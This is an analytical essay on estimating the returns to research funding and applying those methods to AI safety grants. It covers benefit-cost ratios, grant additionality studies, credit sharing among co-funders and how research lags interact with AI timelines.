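Suppose the United States stopped all research forever, and output per person then stayed constant instead of growing by 1.8% a year. If yearly output is 100 today and the discount rate is 5%, constant output has a present value of 100 / 0.05, or 2,000. Output growing at 1.8% has a present value of 100 / (0.05 − 0.018), or 3,125, so research is worth the difference, 1,125. Research costs 2.7% of output each year, and this spending grows with output, so its present value is 2.7 / 0.032, or about 84. The benefit-cost ratio is therefore 1,125 / 84,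 or about 13.

The same steps work with symbols. Let *y* be output, *x* research spending, *g* the growth rate and *r* the discount rate. The benefit is *y*/(*r* − *g*) − *y*/*r*, which simplifies to *yg*/[*r*(*r* − *g*)]. The cost is *x*/(*r* − *g*). When we divide one by the other, *r* − *g* cancels, leaving

**benefit-cost ratio = (g / r) / (x / y)**

A quick calculation shows why this is right. One year of research costs 2.7% of a year's output and raises output by 1.8% in every later year. At a 5% discount rate, that permanent gain is worth 1.8 / 0.05, or 36% of a year's output. The benefit is therefore 36 / 2.7, or 13.3 times the cost. The internal rate of return is 1.8 / 2.7, or 67%.

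The ratio moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the baseline | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| No change | 13.3 |
| Discount rate of 2% | 33.3 |
| Discount rate of 10% | 6.7 |
| Benefits start 10 years later | 8.1 |
| Benefits start 20 years later | 4.9 |
| Half of growth would have happened anyway | 6.7 |
| Costs include businesses' net investment | 5.3 |
| Costs include all the extra capital that growth requires | 4.0 |
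| True growth is 1.1 points higher than the statistics | 21.5 |
| Benefits include longer lives, valued conservatively | 15.8 |

The two rows about investment are there because many ideas are useless until somebody builds them into something. A better microprocessor design, for example, helps nobody until a factory makes the chip. Net business investment averages 4.0% of US output, so including it raises the yearly cost from 2.7% to 6.7% of output. The row about true growth reflects an old worry that statisticians miss improvements in products, and so overstate inflation and understate growth.

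Jones and Summers conclude that research conservatively returns about $5 of benefit per dollar, and that $10 or $20 is easy to defend. They also say it is difficult to make the return look low even with several corrections at once, but that depends on how pessimistic the corrections are. If half of growth would have happened anyway, the benefit of a year's research falls from 36% of a year's output to 18%. If the benefits also take 20 years to arrive, their present value is 6.6%. The research itself costs 2.7%. Including all the extra capital adds 6.3%, but businesses don't buy it until they use the ideas, so its present value is 2.3%. The return is then 6.6 / 5.0, or about $1.30 per dollar.

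Research still returns more than it costs in that case, but barely. The calculation is good evidence that research as a whole has been worth its cost, but much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the return.

The most important assumption is that growth would stop without research. It comes from standard growth theory, and nobody has tested it directly. Workers also improve how they do their jobs without a research budget, and economists can't say with any confidence how much this adds to growth. American growth also depends on foreign research, which the 2.7% leaves out, while other countries benefit from American research.

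The ratio is also hard for a public funder to apply because the 2.7% includes everything companies spend on research, and almost two-thirds of US research and development is product development. The ratio could be 13 for total spending and much higher or lower for the government's part.

### What happens after research budgets change

To isolate the effect of public research, economists can check whether productivity grew faster after the government spent more on research. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't account for. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens compare ten-year changes in productivity with ten-year changes in public research capital, which is accumulated past research spending minus depreciation. They find that a 1% increase in public research capital is associated with about 0.17%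 higher productivity.

A correlation between public research spending and later productivity could easily mislead. Congress might cut research in a recession, which can also harm productivity for years. It might also fund a technology because that technology already looks promising, in which case the productivity gain would have come anyway. The Chase estimate for NASA did not adequately address these problems.

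*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens 2023, last revised December 2025) tries to solve these problems by looking at why budgets changed. It uses research appropriations from 1947 to 2019 for five agencies that usually account for about 90% of federal research spending: NASA, the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. It uses appropriations instead of spending because Congress votes the money long before anyone spends it, so people can anticipate spending increases.

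They found 257 significant changes, meaning a rise of at least 5% or a cut of at least 2.5% after inflation. For each change they read budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find the motive. They dropped 46 changes whose motive had to do with the state of the economy, such as the extra health research money in the 2009 stimulus package and some of the cuts early in the Reagan administration. Most of the other changes had a long-term goal that had little to do with the business cycle, such as putting a man on the moon or Nixon's "war on cancer".

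They then estimated how productivity developed over the 15 years after each kind of change, compared with predictions based on earlier data on productivity, public and private research capital, military spending news and stock prices in technology-heavy industries. They included stock prices because investors may spot a promising technology before it affects productivity.

After an increase in nondefence research, productivity barely changes for several years, then rises slowly until it is about 0.2% higher for each 1% of extra government research capital. The intermediate effects also happen in a sensible order, with valuable patents starting to increase before productivity does. The number of researchers rises after three to eight years, and new science and engineering doctorates peak after about ten years at over 1% above their previous path.

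Some of the productivity gain comes from the additional schools, roads and power systems that state and local governments build after these increases. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtract an estimate of that infrastructure's contribution and get an elasticity of 0.11, meaning that 1% more government research capital raises productivity by 0.11%. Government research capital averages about 6% of GDP, so 1% of it equals 0.06% of GDP. Dividing 0.11 by 0.06 gives a return of about 180% a year. A more direct estimate gives 171%, meaning that an extra dollar of research capital adds $1.71 to yearly output.

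Private research spending also rises by up to 20 cents for each federal dollar. Public money therefore doesn't seem to displace private money at this scale, although an individual company may take a grant for work it would have done anyway.

### How far to trust the estimate

Fieldhouse and Mertens get returns between 140% and 210% across their reliable specifications. The range was 150–300% in their first version, from May 2023, and had narrowed by the November 2024 version. The 140–210% range shows how much their central estimates vary under different reasonable choices, not the margin of error around each estimate. For the 171% estimate, the 95% confidence interval runs from 107% to 222%. When they estimate defence and nondefence research together, using both kinds of budget change, the interval runs from 12% to 379%.

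Much of the estimate's precision comes from the space race. Excluding NASA leaves the estimated effect about the same size but makes it far less certain. Excluding the years around 1960 makes it only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. The evidence is therefore strongest for a period when American research was very different from today's, and the authors say that returns may differ in the future.

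The study of motives also matters less than one might expect. Adding back the 46 dropped changes hardly alters the results, so a dispute over a few classifications can't overturn the finding. But the argument then rests mainly on the timing of the appropriations and on how well past data predict productivity. If Congress tends to fund fields that are about to take off, in ways that stock prices and the other data don't capture, the estimate is too high.

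The estimated elasticities for defence research range from −0.13 to 0.20, and none differs significantly from zero. Secrecy may keep military discoveries out of civilian hands, and more of the money goes to developing particular weapons than to basic research. The benefits could also take more than 15 years to appear. These estimates measure only business productivity, so even a perfect one would leave out the military benefits that are the main purpose of defence research. The best available method therefore can't confirm or refute the claim that DARPA's AI research repaid its cost.

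In *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (2024), Arnaud Dyèvre starts with individual companies and their patents rather than the whole economy. His estimates rely on differences in how exposed companies are to changes in federal research funding, and on differences in how lenient patent examiners are, which make it partly luck whether an invention gets a patent. He concludes that falling government research spending explains about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since the Second World War. Fieldhouse and Mertens put it at a fifth to a quarter, which is encouragingly close given how different the methods are. Dyèvre also finds that publicly funded research benefits other firms two to three times as much as private research does, though his data cover a narrower set of benefits than a whole-economy estimate.

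### Why internal rates of return exaggerate

Agricultural economists have followed Griliches's example for more than sixty years, so agriculture has the largest collection of estimates. Most are internal rates of return. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) gives 40–60% a year as the commonly believed range, but notes that it is still disputed. *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D* (Rao, Hurley and Pardey, 2020) reports a median of 37.5% across 2,627 estimates.

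A project that costs $1 million and then saves consumers $375,000 a year for 30 years has an internal rate of return of 37.5%. If the $1 million itself grew at 37.5% a year, it would become $14 billion over the same period, which nobody thinks the typical agricultural project achieved. Consumers' gains would reach that amount only if they could reinvest each year's savings at 37.5%, which they can't.

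Suppose the savings earn 5%. After 30 years, the savings and interest come to $24.9 million. Turning $1 million into $24.9 million over 30 years takes growth of 11.3% a year, less than a third of 37.5%. Economists call this growth rate the modified internal rate of return. Hurley, Rao and Pardey recalculated the published agricultural estimates this way in 2014, and the rates came out far lower. A lower rate doesn't make the research a bad investment, since the project in the example still has a benefit-cost ratio of 5.8 at a 5% discount rate.

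Internal rates of return can mislead, because an estimate with a much higher rate can have a lower benefit-cost ratio. For the whole economy, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a rate of 171%, while Jones and Summers estimate 67%. But Fieldhouse and Mertens assume that research capital loses about 16% of its value each year, whereas Jones and Summers treat the gain as permanent. At a discount rate of 7%, a dollar of public research brings 1.71 / (0.07 + 0.16), or $7.43, of extra output on Fieldhouse and Mertens's figures, and $9.50 under the Jones and Summers formula.

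The internal rate of return also falls sharply when benefits are delayed. If the benefits in the Jones and Summers calculation start 20 years later, the internal rate falls from 67% to 11%, while the benefit-cost ratio falls from 13.3 to 4.9. Rao and colleagues found that the two measures rank agricultural projects very differently, and note that Griliches himself was sceptical of the internal rate. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) uses a benefit-cost ratio instead, and estimates that an international network of agricultural research centres returned 10 to 1 on about $60 billion.

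### What carries over to AI safety

Multiplying an AI safety grant by 5 or 13 would not give its social value, mainly because all of these methods need a measured outcome, such as corn yields or productivity. If safety research prevents a catastrophe, output continues as before, and the data look the same as they would if there had never been any danger. A safety test that delays a profitable AI model would even count as a loss.

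One could adapt the Jones and Summers formula to AI safety by replacing growth with the yearly fall in risk. Estimates of the field's spending would give a rough but usable denominator, but nobody has measured the numerator. The original formula assumes that growth would stop without research, so the adapted one would assume that risk would not fall without safety research. But AI companies have commercial reasons to make their systems reliable, so some of the fall would probably happen anyway.

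A study like Fieldhouse and Mertens's would also be hard to do for AI safety. They had 74 years of data and hundreds of budget changes, most of which had little to do with the state of the economy. AI safety has had large budgets for only a few years, and funders have often raised them because AI was becoming more powerful. Comparing budgets with accidents or dangerous behaviour could then make safety research look harmful, just as hiring police during a crime wave can make it look as if police cause crime.

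Part of the economists' approach could still work for AI safety. Some changes in safety funding have nothing to do with AI, for example when a donor loses a fortune. An economist could measure how the number of researchers, papers or new doctorates changed afterwards. This would show whether money produces more safety research, but not whether the research reduces risk.

Even with a good measure of risk, these methods would produce an average over large programs. The USDA Economic Research Service notes that published rates of return on agricultural research describe past research, while a funding decision needs an estimate for the projects now under consideration. Jones and Summers offer an argument for using the average as a guide. They cite a study of a leading venture capital firm whose first scores for start-ups had almost no relation to how the start-ups later performed. If research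 funders are equally bad at telling good projects from poor ones, the next project they fund should be about as good as those they have already funded.

That argument is plausible for basic research in a large field, where there are always more projects and people to do them. It is weaker for a small field whose budget doubles or triples within a year, because the next grant may go to someone with less experience or pay more for the same work. To estimate additionality, which the argument does not cover, a funder also needs evidence about what happens to applicants who are turned down.

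## How can a funder tell what would have happened without its grant?

A simple comparison of applicants who won a grant with applicants who didn't usually overstates the grant's effect, because funders try to choose the better applicants. Suppose a funder supports 20 of 100 research groups, and over the next five years each winner publishes six papers while each of the other groups publishes three. If the winners would have published five papers each without the money, each grant added one paper, not the three that the comparison suggests. The other two are there because the funder chose groups that were already more productive.

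Funders have some reason to credit their grants with successes that would have happened anyway, since a manager can build a good record by picking projects that don't need the money. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten proposes that the government stop rewarding managers for funding projects that firms would undertake without a subsidy, but he concedes this would be hard to do. Comparing each funded applicant with a similar rejected one helps only if the economist can see everything about the applicants that the funder saw.

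### Applicants near the cutoff

Economists get a better estimate of a grant's effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who barely won with applicants who barely lost. Suppose reviewers score 100 applications and the money runs out after the 20th. Scores are noisy, so the 20th and 21st applicants are probably about equally good, and which of them got the grant is nearly random. One pair is too little evidence, so economists combine many funding rounds, plot applicants' later results against their scores, and measure how far the results jump at the cutoff.

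Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line can fail if someone can nudge a favourite over it. The method is also limited when a funder skips well-scored proposals for others that fit its priorities, as *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* points out. It measures a grant's effect on borderline applicants, who may differ from the best ones.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) applied the method to standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using applications from 1980 to 2000. The NIH did not always follow the scores, so Jacob and Lefgren used an applicant's position relative to the cutoff to predict who would get a grant, and then compared publications. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that researchers who lose an NIH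 grant move to another source of funding.

If that is right, the extra paper cost less than $1.7 million. If the average loser near the cutoff raised $1.2 million elsewhere, for example, winners had only $500,000 more to spend, and that smaller sum bought the extra paper. *Early-career setback and future career impact* measured the funding gap for junior NIH applicants. Those who narrowly missed received $0.29 million less per person from the NIH over the first five years than those who narrowly won, but the two groups received about the same over the next five. The narrow winners also got more from the National Science Foundation, so other funders did not simply make up the difference in this group. Yet the near misses went on to do better work than the narrow winners. Some of the near misses had given up research, which would raise the average of those who stayed, but this doesn't seem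 to explain the whole difference.

Small energy companies had fewer alternatives. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied Department of Energy grants under the Small Business Innovation Research program. Officials rank the applicants in each competition before a separate office decides how many will win. Because the officials don't know the cutoff, they can't easily push a favourite over it. Howell had to pool many competitions because each has about 11 applicants and 1.7 winners on average, according to her 2019 report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*.

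An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reports that a first-stage grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. So of every 100 winners, about nine attracted venture capital because of the grant and ten would have attracted it anyway. The second-stage grants, worth $1 million, had no clear effect on venture capital.

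The effect was larger for young companies and when private money was scarce. In Howell's report, a grant's effect on patents (weighted by how often later patents cite them) fell by 20% with each award the company had already won. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a 2022 NBER summary of her research, she adds that awards seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. By analogy, a first grant to an unknown safety researcher may add more than a fifth grant to an established lab, although nobody has tested this.

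Howell also found that officials' ranks did not predict how well companies did later, once she accounted for the award itself. If AI safety grantmakers are equally poor at ranking applicants, even a crude comparison of their winners and losers would be only mildly biased, and much of their ranking effort would be wasted.

### What happens to the replacement money

Comparing winners with losers misses a grant's effect on other projects. Suppose the NIH turns down a researcher, a charity pays for her work instead, and the charity then has to reject another project that is three-quarters as good. A cutoff study would find that the NIH grant makes no difference, because she does the same work either way. But the NIH grant would have let the charity fund the other project, so its value is the value of that project, or three-quarters of hers. Jacob and Lefgren's small effect is therefore weak evidence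 that NIH money is wasted.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoid part of this problem by comparing whole research areas, such as the study of cell signalling in cancer. They look at applications in a narrow band around each cutoff and expect half of them to win. If an area has ten applications in the band and seven win, it has received two more grants than expected. They then count private companies' patents in that area, including those that do not cite any NIH research, so the count would reflect any loss of private research.

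An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one patent for every two to three grants. Half of these patents concerned a different disease from the one the NIH had been funding. A study of individual grantees could easily miss this benefit. The result doesn't show what the patents are worth to patients, or whether the extra scientists in one area left another with too few.

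Replacement money can also change the research. The NBER summary describes a study of people working on grants at 22 American universities. The study found that a fall in federal funding nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech start-up and doubled the chance of being named an inventor on a patent. Researchers also published less, especially the more basic and more cited work, partly because they shifted toward private funders, which have an incentive to keep the results. A safety researcher who replaces a lost foundation grant with company money may also keep working but publish less.

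### Researchers who would have worked elsewhere

A grant can pay for research and still add little if there are few extra people to do it. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists and engineers responds only weakly to pay, so when the government spends more on research, much of the increase goes into higher wages. Goolsbee (1998) found this in American wage data in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is related to defence.

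Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research spending may be 30–50% too high. If so, a program that seems to add 100 years of research adds only 67 to 77. The spending also hurts employers that receive none of it. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, quotes Goolsbee's example of computer makers, who have to pay their electrical engineers more when the government hires engineers for its own projects.

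As an invented example, suppose the AI safety field has 1,000 researchers who cost $250,000 each, and funders add $50 million a year to the existing $250 million. At the old rate of pay, the new money would hire 200 people. But if a 10% rise in pay attracts only 5% more researchers, pay has to rise by about 13%, to $282,000, before employers can fill all the positions they have money for. The new grants then employ 177 people, while the old budgets cover 887 instead of 1,000. The field grows by 64 researchers, about a third of the 177 on the new grants.

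This is probably too gloomy over a longer period. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the number of American researchers rises three to eight years after a budget increase. Higher pay also isn't always a sign of a shortage. Howell and Brown found in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?* that small companies used part of their research grants to raise the pay of existing staff, especially those who had been there longest. They explain that these companies had been short of cash and had in effect borrowed from their employees by promising better pay later. But AI safety budgets have grown so fast that the short run matters, and AI companies can outbid most nonprofits.

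For a single hire, the answer depends on what the researcher would have done otherwise and on who takes her place. The table below, which again uses invented numbers, assumes her work in the new post is worth 10 points a year to AI safety.

| Without the grant she would have worked | What her old post loses | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the field | 0 | 10 |
| At another safety nonprofit (9 points), which replaces her with a newcomer (6 points) | 3 | 7 |
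| On an AI company's safety team (8 points), which does not replace her | 8 | 2 |
| On an AI company's safety team (12 points), which does not replace her | 12 | −2 |

The last row is possible because a company's own staff may have access to models and decisions that outsiders lack. If the replacement comes from a third safety organisation instead of from outside the field, that organisation loses a worker, and the funder has to trace each further replacement until someone new enters the field or a post stays empty. In the first row, society also loses whatever she would have done in her other job, which could be quite valuable but doesn't count toward AI safety.

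### What grantees and funders report

Surveys of grantees are the main public evidence on these alternatives. MATS, a research fellowship that places people with experienced AI safety mentors, has asked its participants what they would otherwise have done, allowing them to choose several answers. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they might have done it with a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. MATS therefore seems to have improved or sped up alignment research that many participants would have done in some form anyway.

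The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. If they all meant a 25% chance, the program was responsible for about 20% of the publications, and if they all meant 75%, for about 59%. Fewer than half of the alumni answered the survey. MATS warns that its 2025 survey of 123 alumni also attracted the more engaged and successful ones, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

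In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 training programs and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. All 17 score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they could make such a comparison. She also notes that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and suspects that such people would have gone into alignment research anyway. She seems right as far as the stipend goes, but they might not have found equally good mentors without MATS.

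Her article adds that a placement enlarges the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the job. None of the 17 programs has published anything on the second condition. She found only one organisation that comes close to doing so, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where its headhunting led an employer to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

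Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people just above and below the admission line. This may work because small differences in score mean little. In one set of ratings she cites, a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior ones, and the typical rating moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. But someone who works with the training program ML4Good objected in the comments that a course for fifteen people exists mainly for the best three, whom a borderline comparison would leave out. Thomas-Walters replied that the best people are also the most likely to succeed without the program. Both points are plausible, and nobody can tell which matters more without data on the strongest applicants.

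Retrospective reviews by funders are scarcer. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) describes what became of early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety among other causes. To keep costs down, Sempere used public information and did not contact the grantees. A review like this can show whether a grantee produced anything, but not whether another funder would have paid for the work. Someone from MATS commented on Thomas-Walters's article that Coefficient Giving had conducted several detailed investigations of the program's impact but never published them. Some of the best evidence on additionality may therefore be unpublished.

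### Projects with several funders

Suppose two funders each give $1 million to a project that costs $2 million and produces $10 million of benefit, and neither would have paid for it alone. Each grant's counterfactual value is then the full $10 million, so the two values add up to twice the benefit.

The Shapley value divides the $10 million by averaging how much each funder adds on joining, across every possible order of joining. Whichever funder joins first adds nothing, because half a project is worthless, and the second adds $10 million. A and B each join first in one of the two possible orders, so each averages $5 million, and the shares add up to the total.

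Now suppose that either funder would have paid the full $2 million if the other had refused. Each one's counterfactual value for this project is then zero, but A's contribution saves B $1 million. If B's next-best project returns $3 per dollar, A has added $3 million of benefit elsewhere. Ignoring the savings, the Shapley value of this project is again $5 million each, because whichever funder joins first now adds the project's full value. The Shapley value therefore doesn't show whether the project needed both funders or only one.

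Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that donors should maximise their Shapley value. He uses an example from Rohin Shah in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15 units, or each can separately fund one worth 10. Each has a counterfactual value of 15 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so maximising counterfactual value favours the joint project, even though the separate projects produce 20 units in total. Each has a Shapley value of 7.5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so maximising Shapley value favours the better plan. *Cooperative or competitive altruism* agrees, arguing that donors who count only counterfactual value take too much credit for what others helped to do.

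Counterfactual reasoning can trap Alice and Bob in the joint project. Once both have chosen it, either of them leaving alone would lose 15 units to gain 10. But the Shapley value can mislead them too. If Bob has already paid his half and can't get it back, Alice would compare her Shapley value of 7.5 for the joint project with 10 for her separate project and fund the separate one, leaving the world with 10 units instead of 15. Sempere's informal proof that Shapley maximisers reach the best overall result assumes that everyone can still change plans. In that case, they could also just list the possible plans and choose the one with the highest total.

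Shapley values also depend on how you count the participants. In another of his examples, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders and gets 500,000 more people vaccinated in an Indian state. If the government that supplies the vaccines counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 people, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000 people, at $2.20 each, even though the charity has done the same thing. By the same logic, AI safety funders would each get less credit if Coefficient Giving counted as several teams instead of one organisation.

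So the counterfactual is the better guide for a funder deciding whether to make a grant, provided it includes what the other funders would do with their money. Reporting what several funders have achieved together, or rewarding past contributions, requires shares that add up to the total, as Shapley values do. Dividing credit in proportion to money is simpler and also gives each funder $5 million in the example above, but it gives the researchers no credit.

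Counterfactuals are also harder to estimate when a project is worthless below a certain size. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise charity evaluators for assuming that benefits change smoothly with the amount of money. A funder's first $1 million toward a project that needs $2 million may achieve nothing or make the whole project possible, depending on whether someone else funds the rest.

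AI safety funders often consider what other funders are doing when they make grants. *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes splitting the cost of one researcher's project with another fund. It also describes a grant to Ought, a nonprofit working on alignment, made partly because Ought got almost all its money from two sources. Ought was limited more by hiring than by funding, so the grant probably did more for its financial security than for its research. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, the fund referred two grants worth $120,000 to private funders and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1–1.5 million to fill its own budget gap. It would therefore have been wrong to treat the referred applicants as an unfunded group, and a donor who filled the budget gap first might mainly have saved the Survival and Flourishing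 Fund some money.

A funder in this position can at least write down its guesses about what the others will do. Suppose that, for the $2 million project, A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will pay half if A offers the other half, and a 20% chance that B will pay for everything if A declines. A's offer raises the chance of the project by 40 percentage points, which is worth $4 million. It also raises B's expected spending from $400,000 to $600,000. If B's other grants return $2 per dollar, that extra $200,000 would otherwise have produced $400,000 of benefit, so the offer is worth $3.6 million. A expects to spend $600,000, because it keeps its money if B refuses, so it gets $6 of benefit per dollar instead of the $10 it might have claimed.

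Funders partly control these probabilities. If each waits for the other in the hope of saving money, a good project can sit unfunded for months. A grant from a respected funder might also encourage others to give, and a refusal might discourage them. Evidence from small companies suggests this effect is weak. Santoleri et al., in *The effects of R&D grants*, found that European firms improved when they received money but not when they received only an official mark of quality. But venture investors have their own ways of judging a company, while a small AI safety funder with two staff may rely much more on Coefficient Giving's decisions. The simplest remedy is for funders to tell each other, before they decide, what they would do if the others stayed out.

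## What happens to the value of safety research when results take years?

Delay can reduce the value of AI safety research by much more than the few percent a year that economists usually discount future benefits, because a method for controlling an AI system is of little use once that system has done its damage. A funder therefore needs to estimate both how long the research will take to produce results and how much time will be left to use them.

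### The 17-year figure

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on how long health research takes to reach patients. It found that three well-known estimates of 17 years, a figure people in health policy often repeat, measured different things.

Balas and Boren measured the time from the original research to doctors' use of the result. They got 17 years by adding up lags from separate studies of different stages. One of those studies gave a range of 6–13 years, and including the full range makes the total 17–23 years. Another team started with recent papers on five advances in newborn care and traced their citations back through four generations of research. Three of the advances took 17 years, one took 13 and one took 21. Wratschko measured the time from discovering a drug to selling it and found an average of 12 years, with 17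 at the top of her range.

Other studies in the review differ even more:

| Research | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS trials | Trial registration | Publication | 5.5 (median) |
| Mental health, UK | Publication | Clinical guideline | 9 (range 6–11) |
| Heart disease, UK | Publication | Clinical guideline | 13 (range 9–14) |
| New drugs | Research that made the drug possible | Sale | 28 (range 11–67) |
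| Highly cited treatments | First description | Highly cited paper | 24 (middle half 14–44) |

Lags vary within a single disease too. Clot-dissolving drugs became a standard recommendation after a heart attack six years after there was evidence for them. Doctors also gave heart attack patients preventive lidocaine for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Only one study in the review followed research through to use in practice.

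Several of the studies also began with a successful treatment and worked backwards, which leaves out research that nobody ever used. The 17-year figure is therefore at best the typical lag for research that succeeds, and a funder deciding what to support also has to account for research that doesn't.

Lags can shrink in an emergency. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written early in the pandemic, discussed how a 17-year lag might be cut to 17 months. Britain authorised a vaccine in December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. But that vaccine relied on decades of work on messenger RNA, so the lag is much longer if measured from the start of that work.

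Agricultural lags tend to be longer. George Shull published his experiments on crossing inbred corn in 1908, and American farmers did not plant hybrid corn in large numbers until the 1930s. In a 2010 book on American farm productivity, Alston and colleagues estimated that research has its largest effect about 24 years after the spending and continues to have some effect for about 50 years. The 24-year estimate isn't directly comparable with the health figures, which measure the time to first use.

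### From paper to released AI model

Lags are probably shorter in machine learning because AI developers don't have to wait for clinical trials or growing seasons. For some safety techniques, the lags have been very short.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers people prefer. Christiano and colleagues published the best-known early paper in June 2017, and OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its business customers in January 2022, four and a half years later. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. Anthropic published this method in December 2022 and released Claude, which it had trained with it, three months later. In January 2025 the company published a paper on constitutional classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and four months later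 it released Claude Opus 4 with such filters.

Anthropic's lags were short partly because the company did the research itself and published it when the method was nearly ready to use. A university group would still have had to persuade a developer to adopt the method. The first lag would also be more than 13 years if counted from 2008, when Knox and Stone were already training a Tetris program with human feedback. All three cases are successes, picked because developers adopted them, so they show that a useful result can reach a released model within months, but not that a typical one will.

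### The chance of being in time

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone builds the decisive AI systems, meaning those whose behaviour determines whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose also that safety results are worthless after that. A result that takes *n* years then arrives in time with probability 0.8ⁿ, which is 51% for 3 years, 11% for 10 years and 2% for 17 years. This is equivalent to discounting at 25% a year. At an ordinary discount rate of 5%, a benefit 17 years away would keep 44% of its value.

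The answer depends heavily on the assumed 20% yearly chance of transformative AI. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He concludes that a book that takes five years to have an impact keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. His estimate is equivalent to a constant yearly chance of about 4.4%. The table below compares this with the 20% case, and with the case of a funder who thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 35% or 5%.

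| Lag | 20% a year | 4.4% a year | Either 35% or 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 51% | 87% | 57% |
| 10 years | 11% | 64% | 31% |
| 17 years | 2% | 47% | 21% |

In the last column, the chance that the deadline arrives in the first year still averages 20%, but a 17-year project is about ten times as likely to finish in time as in the first column. The difference arises because the project has a decent chance if the true annual figure is 5%, and almost none if it is 35%. Uncertainty about the deadline is therefore a reason to fund some slow work.

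A constant 20% a year is more pessimistic than most forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting powerful AI early, but his forecast, which Forethought breaks down by presidential term, implies a 72% chance that a result arriving in January 2029 is in time, 37% for January 2033 and 24% for January 2037. With a constant 20% a year from March 2026, the chances would be 53%, 22% and 9%. Forecast timelines may have shortened since then, for reasons discussed below.

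Using an average lag in the formula is also a mistake. If half of a funder's projects take 3 years and half take 17, the average lag is 10 years, which gives an 11% chance of being in time. Calculating the chance for each project and then averaging gives 27%, almost all of it from the fast projects.

The deadline also changes the value of speeding up a project that someone else would fund later. Suppose a project produces its result three years after it is funded, and the result is worth $2 million if it arrives before the deadline. If the project is funded now, its expected value is about $1.02 million. If another funder pays for it two years from now, its expected value is about $0.66 million. A grant today therefore adds about $370,000, even though the work would have happened anyway.

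Assuming a sharp cutoff is too simple, because a result that arrives after the first dangerous system might still help with the next one, and a result that arrives a week before it may be too late for anyone to use. Ord compares the arrival of general AI to walking into a cloud, where it is hard to say at which step you entered.

### Reasons to spend early and reasons to wait

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives nearsightedness as one main reason to wait. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may find that a different part of the problem was more important, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Better tools may also make the same work easy later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

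Ord also gave reasons to start early. Correcting a mistaken strategy helps more the sooner it happens. Earlier training also helps more, because people can use their skills for longer. A movement can grow exponentially for a while if its recruits bring in others, and Ord guessed that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He was least sure of his last reason, which was that some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end won't speed it up much.

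In a research proposal published by the Future of Life Institute, the Global Priorities Project made a similar distinction, favouring direct safety work if human-level AI is near, and theory and capability building if it is distant. It also planned to estimate nearsightedness by studying how well people had predicted the remedies for earlier problems. Such an estimate would be more convincing than Ord's guess of a tenth, which is not based on data.

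When Ord wrote, the median date in a survey of experts for roughly human-level AI was 2040. The same reasoning now favours more direct research, since there is less time to benefit from growth and researchers can study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. He still thinks the field underrates work that takes five years or more. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after they allow for the deadline. But he also thinks AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he recommends a balanced portfolio.

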